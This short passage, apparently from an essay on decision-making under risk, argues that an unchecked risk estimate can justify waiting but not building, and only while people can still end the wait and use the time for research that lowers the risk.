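An unchecked estimate can therefore be enough to justify waiting even when it is too weak to justify building, but only while people can still end the wait and are using the time to reduce the risk. If nobody did the research, p₂ would equal p₁, and people would face the same decision later, with the added losses from the delay.
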